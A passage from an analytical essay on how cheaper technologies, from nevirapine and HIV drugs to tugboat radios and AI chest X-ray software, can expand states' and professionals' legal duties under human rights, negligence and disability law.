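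The remaining issue was capacity, and evidence from the government's own provinces weakened its case. The Western Cape already reached half of its pregnant women, and Gauteng had added hospitals quickly. Nurses outside the pilot sites were testing and counselling women, then sending them elsewhere for the tablet, in one case to a hospital 60 kilometres away. Botha found "a residual or latent capacity" to prescribe nevirapine beyond the 18 sites and held that the ban on using it there was unreasonable. He also faulted the government for having no plan with dates for reaching everyone else.

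In *Soobramoney*, Addington Hospital could take another patient only by putting existing ones at risk, while a clinic that already tested and counselled pregnant women could hand over a tablet without turning anyone away. This explains the different outcomes better than Botha's view that *Soobramoney* was about emergency treatment, because Chaskalson had also tested the hospital's refusal against the progressive duty.

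The Constitutional Court upheld Botha's main findings on 5 July 2002 and based its order on the evidence about capacity. The government had to make nevirapine available at once wherever testing and counselling existed, and take reasonable measures to extend both to places without them. The judges declined to treat the drug as part of a minimum core that the state owed regardless of resources. They also dropped Botha's requirement that ministers report back to the court. According to ESCR-Net's *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign (TAC)*, some provinces complied only after further pressure, including a contempt action against one of them.

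*Health, human rights and mobilization of resources for health* uses the two judgments to argue that courts have no principled way of deciding between competing claims. That may be true of cases in between, where a treatment costs a few thousand rand and needs some extra staff. But the nevirapine case hardly called for such a choice, because the drug was nearly free and the nurses were already there. When a technology becomes cheap enough, judges can provide it to one patient without depriving another, and they become much more willing to intervene.

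### A list that can change the duty

In international law, a technology can also become part of a state's duty without a court case. States' minimum core obligations include providing essential drugs, and the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights left it to the World Health Organization (WHO) to define which drugs are essential. WHO has published a model list since 1977 and revises it about every two years on the advice of an expert panel. When WHO adds a medicine, the core obligation grows without states signing a new agreement.

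HIV treatment became cheap quickly. At the start of 2001, the standard three-drug combination cost more than $10,000 per patient per year. That February, the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a combination to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) for $350 a year and to governments for $600, as MSF's *AIDS Triple Therapy for Less than $1 a Day* (2001) reported. Two years later, MSF's *Untangling the Web of Price Reductions* (2003) listed the cheapest generic version at $201, compared with $727 from the original manufacturers. By 2011, a common combination cost $61, according to MSF's *Untangling the Web* (2011).

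WHO listed the drugs on 22 April 2002, fourteen months after Cipla's offer. It added ten HIV medicines and extended the listing of two more, including nevirapine, from preventing infection at birth to treating people who already had the virus. The main reason given in the announcement, the Global Fund's *WHO takes major steps to make HIV treatment accessible* (2002), was that studies in developing countries had shown that the medicines worked safely in poor settings. The announcement also said that many combinations were becoming affordable. At the time, fewer than 5 per cent of people in developing countries who needed the drugs could get them.

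Some of the most influential evidence came from Khayelitsha, a poor township outside Cape Town, where MSF and TAC began treating patients with a standard combination in 2001. *Situating Expertise* reports that patients kept to their treatment despite poverty and weak public services, and that the results later informed South Africa's national treatment plan. The government adopted that plan in November 2003, after mass marches and a campaign of civil disobedience.

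On the Committee's reading, a state that supplied no HIV drugs might have been moving too slowly in March 2002, but by May it was failing to meet a core obligation. Patients in Khayelitsha, however, could do little with this change in Geneva until their government adopted a plan and a budget.

Cheaper drugs helped bring about the listing, but people who already believed that patients had a claim to treatment also helped make the drugs cheaper. A WHO official told CBS News in 2002 that the new status could be "used as a tool for negotiation" over further price cuts. Before the nevirapine case, TAC had joined the government's defence when 39 drug companies challenged a law that opened the way to generic medicines. The companies dropped the case, and TAC went on to press them for lower prices.

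WHO also adds expensive medicines to the list. In 2015 it added sofosbuvir, a cure for hepatitis C, when a course cost $84,000 in the United States. The core can therefore expand before a technology becomes affordable. If poverty never excuses a breach, as the strict view holds, a poor state could be in breach from the day a medicine is listed.

AI tools have no comparable route into the core. WHO has kept a list of essential in vitro diagnostics since 2018, but it covers tests on samples such as blood and sputum, not software that reads X-rays. WHO also publishes lists of priority medical devices to guide purchasing. But the Committee's core obligation refers only to drugs, so even an AI tool on one of these lists would not automatically enter the core. In 2021, WHO recommended software for reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis. A health ministry would find that recommendation hard to ignore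 when deciding what counts as an effective use of its money, but the recommendation does not have the legal effect of a place on the medicines list.

### Tugboat radios and an eye test

Negligence law has dealt with cheap inventions for much longer than human rights law has. It requires people to take reasonable care to avoid harming others, and what is reasonable depends partly on what precautions cost.

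In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the east coast of the United States when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver. The owners said that tug companies did not generally supply receivers. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway. An adequate receiver cost little and was reasonably reliable, and he thought a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

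Hand later expressed the general idea as a formula, much like the one Ponce proposed for public authorities. A person must take a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is its burden, P the probability of harm and L the loss. If a radio costs $100 and prevents a 1 per cent chance of losing a $50,000 barge, the owner should buy it, because the expected loss is $500. At $1,000 the owner need not. A fall in price can therefore turn a reasonable omission into a negligent one even though the danger has not changed.

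The legal scholar Richard Epstein has criticised Hand for setting custom aside unnecessarily. The trial judge had found that nearly all coastal tugs already carried radios, so following custom would have led to the same verdict. Epstein also thinks that people who deal with each other by contract usually know better than a judge which precautions are worth paying for. The trial judge's finding weakens the case as an example of law pushing an industry to adopt a technology, since most of the trade may have adopted radios already.

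In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the court went further and overruled a profession's undisputed practice. Barbara Helling had been seeing the same ophthalmologists since 1959. When they finally measured the pressure in her eyes in 1968, she was 32 and glaucoma had already destroyed much of her vision. Experts on both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The Supreme Court of Washington State cited *The T.J. Hooper* and held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, reasoning that they should have given the test because it was simple, cheap and harmless.

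Hand's formula shows both the appeal of this ruling and its weakness. Suppose that the test costs $5 and that losing one's sight is a loss of $500,000. With a probability of 1 in 25,000, the expected loss is $20, so the doctor should test. But if the test wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy patients and each needs $400 of further examination, false alarms add $20 to the average cost. Testing then costs $25 per patient and is no longer worth it, even before counting the cases that treatment cannot save. Critics of *Helling* have complained for decades that the court looked at the price of the test and ignored most of what follows from testing everybody.

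Washington's legislature tried to restore the professional standard in 1975, but the state's supreme court held in 1979 that the *Helling* rule still applied. Courts elsewhere have mostly declined to follow it. I think they were right to be cautious, but more because of this particular test than because of the principle that a profession can fall behind.

### Must a clinician use AI?

English judges give more weight to professional opinion than the *Helling* court did. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. This leaves courts some room to criticise a profession for ignoring useful equipment, as happened in *Marriott* (1999). A family doctor had not sent a man with a head injury back to hospital for further examination. The court considered this indefensible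 because, although the chance of serious bleeding was small, the harm would be very grave and hospitals had the means to check.

Michael Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would eventually require AI in areas of diagnosis where it was demonstrably better than doctors. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that better average results are not enough. A doctor has to decide about one patient, who may differ from the people in the training data, and often cannot tell when the system is likely to fail. Berz cites tests in which hospital prediction models missed up to two thirds of critical injuries. Approval of a medical device also gives a doctor less assurance than approval of a drug. A doctor also cannot adopt an AI system alone, since the National Health Service (NHS) sets out 29 compliance steps for one, 20 of them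 legal requirements.

Berz therefore holds that a duty to use an AI tool arises only after an institution has validated and endorsed it, and only if clinicians have enough information to judge when to rely on it. Its use must also be lawful, which requires regulatory approval, as well as informed consent if AI plays a meaningful part in the patient's care.

The demand for transparency is questionable, since doctors prescribe drugs without knowing the details of the trials. They trust the body that approved the drugs, which suggests that Berz's argument depends mainly on endorsement. A doctor who follows guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on treatments, already has strong evidence of reasonable care, while one who departs from it without explanation risks being found negligent. If the institute recommended an AI tool and a hospital installed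 it, a doctor who never opened it would have a weak defence against a negligence claim.

One study of medical diagnosis supports a duty to consult AI far more than a duty to defer to it. Berz reports that in this study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, groups of AI systems beat 85 per cent of doctors, but groups that combined people and AI did better still, because people and AI made different mistakes. Berz's argument covers systems that find patterns in medical data and leaves aside generative models such as chatbots, so it does not settle what a doctor should do with those.

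The law firm Kennedys sees no current duty in the United Kingdom to use AI, but thinks one could develop. It considers a duty to tell patients about AI options more likely in the nearer term. Since *Montgomery* (2015), doctors have had to explain reasonable alternatives to the treatment they propose. A 2023 ruling lets them leave out options they do not consider reasonable, provided that a responsible body of medical opinion supports their judgement. A doctor could therefore leave out an AI second opinion only while such a body supported the view that it was not a reasonable option.

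### Cost tests in disability law

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 makes businesses' duties to disabled customers depend partly on cost. Shops, restaurants, private clinics and other businesses open to the public must remove physical barriers in existing buildings where this is "readily achievable", meaning it can be done without much difficulty or expense. They must also provide aids such as interpreters or captions so that disabled customers can communicate effectively, unless this would fundamentally alter the service or impose an "undue burden", which the Act's regulations define as significant difficulty or expense. Both tests depend on the business's resources, so a hotel chain may have to install a ramp even if a corner shop would not.

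These tests apply continuously. The US Department of Justice advises businesses that they may later have to remove a barrier they could not readily remove at first, if circumstances change. If the price of a portable ramp falls from $3,000 to $300, a small shop can become obliged to provide one without any new law. Likewise, a clinic that turned down live captions at $150 an hour could have to provide them once they cost $5 an hour. The captions would still have to be accurate enough for a deaf patient to follow the consultation, because the Act requires effective communication.

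A change in technology can lead to a more definite rule, as it did for cinemas. Digital projection made it much easier to send captions to a device at the viewer's seat. In 2016 the Department of Justice required cinemas to supply these devices for digital screenings, but left out cinemas that still showed films on analogue reels. A cinema could argue that supplying the required number would be an undue burden, but it still had to provide as many as it could afford.

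### What made a low price binding

Falling prices created duties fastest where the law already had an enforceable cost test. Under disability law, a lower price can in principle create a duty without any further decision, although in practice a shop may do nothing until a customer complains. South Africa's constitution also had a cost test, "within its available resources", and the Treatment Action Campaign (TAC) won its first judgment less than four months after it sued.

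An authoritative list was neither necessary nor sufficient. WHO had listed nevirapine for preventing infection at birth before the Constitutional Court ruled, but the listing had not persuaded the South African government to provide the drug widely. Hand ruled on radios without a list of approved ones. A list matters most where no court will examine the evidence itself, as is usual under the Covenant, or where the people who must act cannot judge a product on their own, as Berz says of doctors and AI.

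Proof of benefit mattered more. The nevirapine ruling relied on trials in a setting much like South Africa's, and WHO cited evidence from poor countries when it listed the HIV drugs. *Helling* is the exception, and few courts have followed it, mainly because the ruling did not address what happens after a positive test. Capacity was just as important in practice. Even if Addington had received free dialysis machines in 1997, it would have lacked the nurses to run them.

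None of these changes was immediate. The final order on nevirapine came two years after the free offer. By ESCR-Net's figures, wide use of the drug could have prevented 30,000 to 40,000 infections in children in each year of that delay. The WHO added HIV treatment to its list fourteen months after Cipla's offer, and South Africa had a national plan nineteen months after that. The ruling on tugboat radios came four years after the barges sank. Ophthalmologists had been able to measure eye pressure with a simple instrument since 1905.

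## What have UN human rights bodies said about AI and these rights?

WHO's medicines list can expand a state's duties because the core obligation under the right to health refers to it. There is no such list for AI tools, but some of them may become part of the core obligation through the right to science. Article 15 of the Covenant gives everyone the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights interpreted this right in *General comment No. 25* (2020). The Committee counts medical applications and information technology among the applications of science, so X-ray software falls within the right.

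### How close must the link to another right be?

A state owes more when a technology is more closely connected to another right. At a minimum, the Committee wants everyone to have equal access to the applications of science, "particularly when they are instrumental" to other economic, social and cultural rights. Many technologies are instrumental to health care, including appointment-scheduling software.

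For health, the Committee adds a firmer duty to make available to everyone the best applications of science needed for the highest attainable standard of health. States must do this to the maximum of their available resources, but they may take all the Covenant rights into account, for example by weighing faster diagnosis against schools and housing.

The strictest wording is in the core obligations, which require states to ensure access to applications that are "critical to the enjoyment of the right to health" and other rights under the Covenant. The Committee did not define "critical" or ask anyone to keep a list of critical applications. Detecting tuberculosis is surely critical, because treatment depends on it, but software is only one way to do it. Where a daily courier could take the images to a radiologist, the software would be useful but not critical. The case for calling it critical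 is much stronger in a district with no courier, no radiologist and no connection fast enough to send images. An AI tool could therefore be critical in one province but not in the next, whereas WHO adds a medicine to its essential medicines list for all countries at once.

In the same comment, the Committee took the more lenient of its two positions on poverty, so a state that fails to meet a core obligation under the right to science can argue in its defence that it made every reasonable effort. Patients who relied on this right could claim a wider range of technologies, but their government would have an excuse that it would not have under the stricter reading of the right to health.

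In the comment, the Committee also told states to prefer safe and effective generics to brand-name drugs in their health plans, to make better use of available resources. The same reasoning favors the cheaper of two X-ray readings of equal quality. States should also give priority to innovations that serve people living in poverty, and ensure that those people can obtain them.

Buying a product does not fully meet these duties. The Committee asked states to use the maximum of their resources to "overcome hurdles that any person may face" in benefiting from new technologies. It wanted public institutions, especially in health and education, to have a clear mandate to do so. Training health professionals to use modern technologies is a core obligation. If the ministry bought licences for the district but trained nobody to use the software, it would fall short of its duties.

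### Advanced, but also accepted

The Committee defines quality as the most advanced and current science "available at the time" that specialists generally accept and can verify. The standard therefore changes as science advances, and a method that met it in 2010 may not meet it now. But the requirements that science be both advanced and generally accepted often conflict, because few specialists may have tested the most advanced tool and general acceptance takes years.

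The most natural reading is that a tool must meet all the conditions together. WHO's 2021 recommendation is evidence that X-ray software for tuberculosis is accepted, but a medical chatbot released last month has not had time to gain acceptance, however well it performs in its developer's own tests. This requirement protects patients, but it is hard to apply to AI because a developer may replace a model before independent researchers have finished checking it. A state could certify a product on condition that the developer submits each major update for a shorter test.

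A core obligation to align government programmes with the best available, generally accepted evidence applies to inaction as well as action. A ministry ignores this obligation if it buys a product on the basis of a sales demonstration or leaves a good independent trial unread for five years.

### Grounds for holding back

The Committee accepts that states may restrict applications of science to keep products safe. Under article 4 of the Covenant, a restriction must have a basis in law, promote the general welfare in a democratic society and be compatible with the nature of the right. The Committee infers that the state must also respect the core obligations, choose the least restrictive measure that would work, and avoid burdens that outweigh the benefits. If one X-ray product failed, a regulator could withdraw it or require a clinician to confirm its readings, so a ban on every such product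 would be hard to defend.

These conditions apply to restrictions, and a ministry that never buys the software hasn't restricted anything. It is judged instead on whether it has used its resources to the maximum, a test that gives it much more discretion. A government may therefore need a better reason to forbid a private clinic to use a tool than to leave public patients without it, which is awkward because the right is mainly meant to help people who can't pay.

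The comment also includes the precautionary principle. When an action or policy may cause unacceptable harm, the state should act to avoid or reduce it even before the science is certain. Unacceptable harm includes threats to life or health, serious and effectively irreversible damage, unfairness to present or future generations, and harm imposed without adequate regard for the rights of those affected. The principle applies more widely to the use of technology than to research, and the Committee warns that it should not prevent beneficial progress.

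Both sides could invoke precaution in the district. Suppose that 10,000 people have a chest X-ray each year, and that 200 of them have tuberculosis that a late report would leave untreated. Software that misses one case in ten would find 180 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the other 9,800 people, 490 would need a further test to rule the disease out. If the ministry kept the software out, it would spare those 490 people the test but leave all 200 patients untreated. Relying on the weekly driver is also a "policy", and on these figures it does more harm than using the software.

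The software does create one new danger. The 20 patients it misses go home believing that their X-rays were clear, whereas patients whose reports are late know that they have no result yet. The ministry could reduce this risk by telling patients to return if they are still coughing after two weeks.

The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights put far more emphasis on restraint in a report published on 18 June 2026, which sets out how states should identify and prevent harm from AI. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the report recommends that states continuously assess how AI systems affect human rights, from design to use, and that they not deploy a system in a high-risk setting if they cannot effectively reduce the risks. The Centre lists law enforcement, border management, welfare administration and military applications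 as high-risk settings. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a summary by a digital-policy project, adds migration. Neither list includes health care or schooling, although software that decided who could have free treatment might well count as welfare administration.

Under the High Commissioner's recommendations on public purchasing, the X-ray ministry would need an independent assessment of the software's effects on human rights before signing a contract, and the contract would have to provide for monitoring and accountability. CADE also lists public registers of government AI systems, human review, and a right to contest decisions made with AI. An earlier UN report, by the rapporteur on freedom of expression, suggested that states consider avoiding any system that could materially harm human rights if nobody can meaningfully audit it.

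Such checks cost money and require expertise that a poor ministry may not have. A ministry that cannot assess a product has a reason to wait, but the High Commissioner also recommends that states invest in the capacity to make these assessments. A ministry that took this advice could not cite its lack of experts indefinitely. Still, the recommendations listed in the two summaries are all about preventing or remedying harm from AI, not supplying AI.

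### Faster progress, and for whom

*Question of the realization of economic, social and cultural rights* (2020), an earlier document by UN Secretary-General António Guterres, gives more support to the case for supplying new technology. It covers digital technology, biotechnology and other fields as well as AI. Guterres wrote that countries can skip stages of technology that richer countries went through, and that this can speed up progressive realization. His example was the mobile phone, which brought services to rural parts of Africa without the landlines that richer countries had built first. He also described tools that improve public decisions "with a view to maximizing the use of available resources", such as the interactive maps that helped Uganda's health ministry decide where to send staff and supplies during a typhoid outbreak in 2015.

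In Ethiopia, the government used satellite data to locate groundwater in drought-stricken areas, and 92 per cent of the new boreholes struck water. Guterres gave no earlier success rate, so the figure does not show how much the satellite data helped. It does illustrate how information can help a government find more water with the same drilling budget. Guterres did not argue that a government breaks the Covenant by not using such a tool. To reach that conclusion, one would have to rely on the duty to use resources to the maximum and show that the tool would work in the country concerned.

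Much of the Secretary-General's report is about people whom new technology does not reach. Families in cities generally have better and cheaper electricity and internet access than those in remote areas, and in developing countries the gap between men's and women's access was growing. A government could pay for an online service that raised the national average while rural children gained nothing. The ban on discrimination applies immediately, so the government could not defend this as the first stage of gradual progress unless it had a real plan to reach those children. In *General comment No. 25* (2021), the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child asked states to overcome digital exclusion, including by giving children free and safe access in public places.

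Cecilia Bailliet, the UN's Independent Expert on human rights and international solidarity, discussed unequal access to AI in her first report to the General Assembly. She addressed the duties of states, companies and civil society to strengthen equal access to technology, and wanted the people affected to have a say in how AI systems process data and make decisions. The Committee had already written that richer states should help developing countries build their scientific capacity, and that research results and their applications should be affordable in those countries.

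Guterres added that digital health technology is "not always necessary or appropriate", which leaves a government room to refuse a tool that does not suit its patients. Citing a report by the Special Rapporteur on the right to education, he said that technology should preferably supplement face-to-face teaching rather than replace it. He also cited another UN expert, who thought that well-designed robots could reduce mistreatment of older people by relieving overworked care staff, though there was a danger that older people would end up alone at home with a machine.

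A preference for supplementing human work affects the budget. A school system that may use AI tutoring only alongside its teachers cannot pay for it out of their salaries, so the tutoring is an extra expense, however small. Children gain only if someone finds the money and the lessons work. The word "preferably" leaves open what a state should do in a village with no teacher. Software might be better than nothing there, but it could also give the government a reason to stop looking for a teacher.

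### Patents, prices and secrets

A technology may also be cheap to run but have an owner who charges a high price for it. The Committee recognises that patents encourage invention, but says states must prevent unreasonably high costs for essential medicines, seeds, schoolbooks and learning materials from undermining the rights of large parts of the population. "Learning materials" could reasonably include tutoring software, though the Committee probably had printed books in mind.

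For medicines, it points to the flexibilities in TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. One is the compulsory licence, which lets another manufacturer make a patented product without the owner's consent. This works fairly well for a tablet, because a competent chemist can usually reproduce it. An AI model also depends on trained parameters and data that the developer may keep secret, so a licence alone does not enable another company to copy it. A ministry would generally do better to negotiate the price before signing a contract, or choose a model that anyone may download.

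Private companies may never build the tool that a poor district needs. The Committee notes that profit-seeking research has neglected diseases that mostly affect the poor, and it asks states to fund research on them, alone or with foreign help. It also suggests incentives, including rewards that separate a developer's income from later sales. For example, one or more governments could offer a fixed sum for software that reads X-rays accurately on old machines, on condition that clinics could use it at cost. The Committee also wants state-funded research data to be public, but medical images would first need strong protection for patients' privacy.

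### Who decides what counts as a benefit?

The Committee reads article 15 as a right to take part in science, including in decisions about its direction, as well as to benefit from it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights supports this reading. Its English text gives everyone a right to "share" in scientific advancement, while the French, Spanish and Russian texts use words meaning "participate".

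The legal scholar Anna-Maria Hubert builds on this in *A Day Late and a Dollar Short* (2026), a commentary on Canada's national AI strategy. She argues that states must inform the public and seek its views on important technologies before they come into wide use. Communities have had some success in blocking data centres, but by then, she writes, companies have long since decided what the technology is for and who bears its risks. She considers the lack of earlier consultation a possible violation of the right to science, for which the state is primarily responsible.

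The general comment supports Hubert only in part. The Committee wrote that "some decisions" about research and the adoption of technology should be open to public scrutiny, and that governments should make science policy through participatory processes "as far as possible". Most governments could say they have met such a flexible standard. Her argument is more convincing on central choices, such as whether a health service should replace human readers at all, than on individual purchases.

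Consultation would also improve the ministry's decision. People in the district could tell it that the clinic has power only in the mornings, or that patients will not return for a second test because the bus fare is a day's wages. These facts affect whether the software would help anyone, and a vendor in another country is unlikely to know them. But a two-year consultation would leave patients waiting for a tool they might well have approved in a week.

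### Has the Committee been silent?

In *The Unforgivable Silence of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights on AI* (2025), Javier Surasky argues that the Committee has failed to keep up with AI. He criticises its most recent general comment, *General comment No. 27* (2025), which covers the environmental side of sustainable development. Surasky dates the comment's adoption to 6 November 2025, but UN Geneva (2025) reported the adoption in its summary of the September session, and the non-governmental organisation CESR says the Committee issued the comment on 30 September.

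Surasky says the Committee left out AI completely, although he also calls the absence of digital technologies "almost total". He objects to the omission because AI uses large amounts of energy and water, and because automated systems already influence who receives climate aid. He says the comment does not require states to assess the effects of such systems. He wants the Committee to publish at least an interpretative note, and asks why AI companies should take human rights seriously if the leading human rights bodies ignore AI.

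Some of Surasky's evidence is weak. He contends that regional human rights systems have set higher standards, but the main European judgment he cites, *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), was about Switzerland's climate policy, not AI. His charge of silence is also more accurate for the 2025 comment than for the Committee's whole record. In 2020, the Committee wrote that AI could bring enormous gains in productivity but could also increase unemployment and reinforce discrimination. It told states to expand the benefits of new technologies while reducing their risks.

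Nearly all the detail that followed was about risks. The Committee called for international regulation, AI systems whose decisions people can explain, and laws requiring technology companies to check how they affect human rights. It also called for retraining for workers who lose their jobs and control over who owns large collections of data. A health minister could use these recommendations to decide how to restrain AI, but would have to infer from the general passages on access when to provide it.

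The Committee promised in 2020 to "constantly monitor the impact of these new technologies" but has published little about AI since. In February 2026, its chair, Preeti Saran, announced that members had held "an initial reflection" on AI and economic, social and cultural rights. The transcript in the United Nations' *Closing of session* (2026) records no conclusions. Other UN bodies had done more. By July 2024 they had produced enough work on digital technology for the UN human rights office to present a survey of it to the Human Rights Council, according to the Geneva Centre's *Presentation of OHCHR's Mapping Report on Human Rights* (2024). In 2025 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights examined how governments and companies buy and use AI.

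The Committee has had little time for new subjects. At the start of the February session, a UN official said the treaty bodies had lost more than 30 per cent of their meeting time in 2025 and expected a 40 per cent cut in 2026. According to the recording, UN Geneva's *Opening of the 79th Session, Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (2026), the Committee had a backlog of 40 state reports, and another 21 states had never submitted a first report, 15 of them more than ten years late. The Committee planned to review eight countries in 2026. At that rate, it would need five years to clear the backlog even if no new reports arrived.

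There is also a case for waiting. General comments take years to prepare, and a list of approved AI uses drawn up in 2020 would have been out of date within three years. The broad phrase "applications of scientific progress" covers tools that nobody had built then. If the Committee acted too early, it could also endorse products that later proved disappointing, after poor states had spent scarce money on them.

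This supports caution about naming products but hardly justifies leaving the principles unclear. The Committee could say what makes a technology "critical", or what a government must show when it decides against a cheap, well-tested tool, without endorsing any software. A general comment on AI is unlikely soon. The Committee's next general comment is to be on armed conflict, and it was still collecting views on it in spring 2026. NORRAG's *Call for inputs* (2026) reports that even a second round of consultation on that comment would depend on resources.

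Ordinary reviews are an easier way for the Committee to begin. Before each one, it sends the government a list of issues to answer. Its programme for November 2026, in the United Nations' *80th session of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, included lists for Burkina Faso, Estonia, Slovakia and Zambia. In such a list, the Committee could ask whether the health ministry has considered software for reading X-rays, what evidence it examined, and why it decided as it did. Individual complaints are less likely to raise the matter, since all 42 that the Committee dealt with in February concerned housing.

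## How much more can a state achieve when AI becomes cheaper?

If the Committee asked a health ministry why it had not adopted software for reading X-rays, the Committee would need some idea of what the ministry could have achieved with it. Researchers usually estimate what a country could achieve by looking at what other countries with similar incomes have achieved.

### The same income buys more health

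In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per person at different dates. Life expectancy rose steeply with income among poor countries and levelled off among rich ones. The whole curve had also moved upwards, so that people in countries with the same income per person lived longer in the 1960s than in the 1930s. Preston attributed 75 to 90 per cent of the worldwide gain in life expectancy to causes other than income, and thought the spread of medical knowledge was an important one.

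The shift is easier to establish than its cause. When Preston later controlled for literacy and food supply as well, the curve for less developed countries still rose by 8.8 years between 1940 and 1970, according to *Mortality and development revisited*. *Education and Health* gives schooling a larger role, noting that in Preston's figures a ten-point rise in literacy was associated with about two extra years of life. The two explanations overlap, since parents who can read may adopt a new vaccine sooner.

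The curve has kept moving, and *Global Disparities in Premature Mortality* (Karlsson, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) gives vaccines, oral rehydration and blood-pressure drugs as examples of cheap inventions that helped. The paper measures the chance of dying before age 70. In 2019 it was 21 per cent in China, compared with the 27 per cent the curve predicted for its income. In sub-Saharan Africa it was 52 per cent, about what the 1981 curve would have predicted for the region's 2019 income. The United States did even worse for its income and was still on the 1976 curve. Cheap medicine had increased what all these places could achieve, but some were decades late in achieving it.

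### Scoring a state against its peers

The Social and Economic Rights Fulfillment (SERF) Index turns this kind of comparison into a score for human rights. Sakiko Fukuda-Parr, Terra Lawson-Remer and Susan Randolph developed it to measure whether states use the maximum of their available resources. For each indicator, such as school enrolment, they plot every country's results against its income per person and fit a curve along the top edge. The curve, which they call the achievement possibilities frontier, represents the best result at each income. The score is:

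S = 100 × (actual value − minimum value) / (frontier value − minimum value)

The minimum is zero for services that depend heavily on the state. For other indicators, it is the worst value any country has recorded since 1990.

Randolph, Badenhorst and colleagues (2025), in *SERF Index Methodology 2025 Update Technical Note*, calculate India's score on the right to food from the share of children under five who are not stunted (unusually short for their age). They put this share at 68.3 per cent in 2022. The minimum is 26 per cent and the frontier is 95.3 per cent, so India has covered 42.3 of the 69.3 percentage points between them and scores 61 per cent. But they also give India's stunting rate as 34.7 per cent, which would leave only 65.3 per cent of children not stunted and lower the score to 57 per cent, so one of the two figures must be a mistake.

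Averaging such scores across five rights gives a country's overall score. Bulatlat's *measuring governments human rights compliance via rights tracker* (2025) reported a score of 75.2 per cent for the Philippines. New Zealand, though wealthy, was in the "very bad" range for food and work in June 2026, according to Amnesty International's *New human rights data shows New Zealand failing to protect basic rights* (2026). A country that scores 100 may still be far from fully realizing these rights, because it has only matched the best that countries at its income level have done.

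A state's score can therefore fall when other states improve. Suppose an indicator measures the share of patients who receive a prompt X-ray report, with a minimum of zero. The best countries at a certain income reach 50 per cent, and another country with the same income reaches 40, which gives it a score of 80. Then the best countries adopt AI and reach 80 per cent. The other country still provides prompt reports to 40 per cent of its patients, but its score drops to 50. To get back to 80, it would have to reach 64 per cent.

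In practice the index would be slow to reflect this. According to the Human Rights Measurement Initiative's *Rights Tracker*, which publishes the scores, a score of 100 is meant to reflect what is possible "given current technologies and knowledge". But Randolph and colleagues fit the frontier to results since 1990 and deliberately keep it stable, because they consider rapid, abrupt changes in the best methods unlikely. This is a fair assumption for sanitation, and it may even hold for AI, since a new diagnostic tool could take years to affect child survival.

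The method has two problems when technology changes quickly. The frontier cannot rise until some country has used the technology well, so if every ministry ignores a good tool, no country's score falls as a result. Once the frontier rises, the researchers apply it to every year in the series. A country's score for 1995 could therefore fall because of software that nobody had in 1995, and it would be wrong to read that fall as a breach.

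Randolph and colleagues also publish an "excess income" measure, which relates more closely to cost. In their example, a country with an income of $20,200 per person has 86.4 per cent of its children free of stunting. The best-performing countries reached the same percentage at $2,400 per person, so the country has 8.42 times the income it needs for that result. A cheaper way to prevent stunting would lower the $2,400 and raise the ratio.

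Both measures use national income rather than the government's budget, so a state cannot excuse itself by collecting little tax. But income is a crude measure of resources. Two countries may be equally rich while only one has trained any radiologists, and the index sets the same standard for both.

### How fast is AI getting cheaper?

The cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Roodman and Bye, of the research group Epoch AI, looked for the cheapest way to reach various scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004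 a question. The cost falls about 75-fold a year just after models first reach a score, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

Indexes of the whole market show prices falling more slowly. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu estimates that the list price per token (the unit of text developers charge for) fell about 40 per cent a year for a given level of ability between January 2025 and July 2026, though the index did not fall in the last six months of that period. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates a fall of 71 per cent a year, using a different method and a longer period. After a year, a task that cost $1 would cost about 8 cents at Epoch's rate, 29 cents at the 71 per cent rate and 60 cents at Zhu's.

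These figures measure different things. Epoch tracks the price of the cheapest model that can do a fixed job, which is the price that matters to a buyer who can switch models. The other two average over many models and ignore how many tokens each needs to finish a task. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, but had data on too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch's result.

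Both indexes show that the price of an existing model hardly falls, which may be their most important finding for a health ministry. Zhu puts the decline at about 7 per cent a year. Two heavily used models became more expensive when their developers ended promotional launch prices, Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Flash in August 2026. Buyers save money by moving to newer models. But a ministry that has tested one version on its own patients cannot simply swap it for another, because the new version may make different mistakes. It has to pay for another round of testing or stay with the old version at nearly the old price.

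None of Epoch's five tests involves reading an X-ray, and the researchers call benchmarks an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. A company that sells diagnostic software also has to recover the cost of clinical trials, regulatory approval, installation and support, so its price per image need not follow the price of computing.

### From the price of a model to the price of a service

Even if the software became almost free, the X-ray would not. The number of people a programme can cover is its budget divided by the full cost per person:

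coverage = budget / (cost of the reading + all other costs)

In an illustrative case, a ministry has $10 million a year for tuberculosis screening. Taking each person's image costs $4, including the technician, the machine and transport. A radiologist's reading costs another $6, so the ministry can screen 1 million people a year. AI then replaces the radiologist's reading, first at $1 per person and later at one cent.

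Screening alone does not cure anyone, so the last column adds a treatment cost of $3 per person screened. That would be the average if one person in a hundred had tuberculosis and each course of treatment cost $300.

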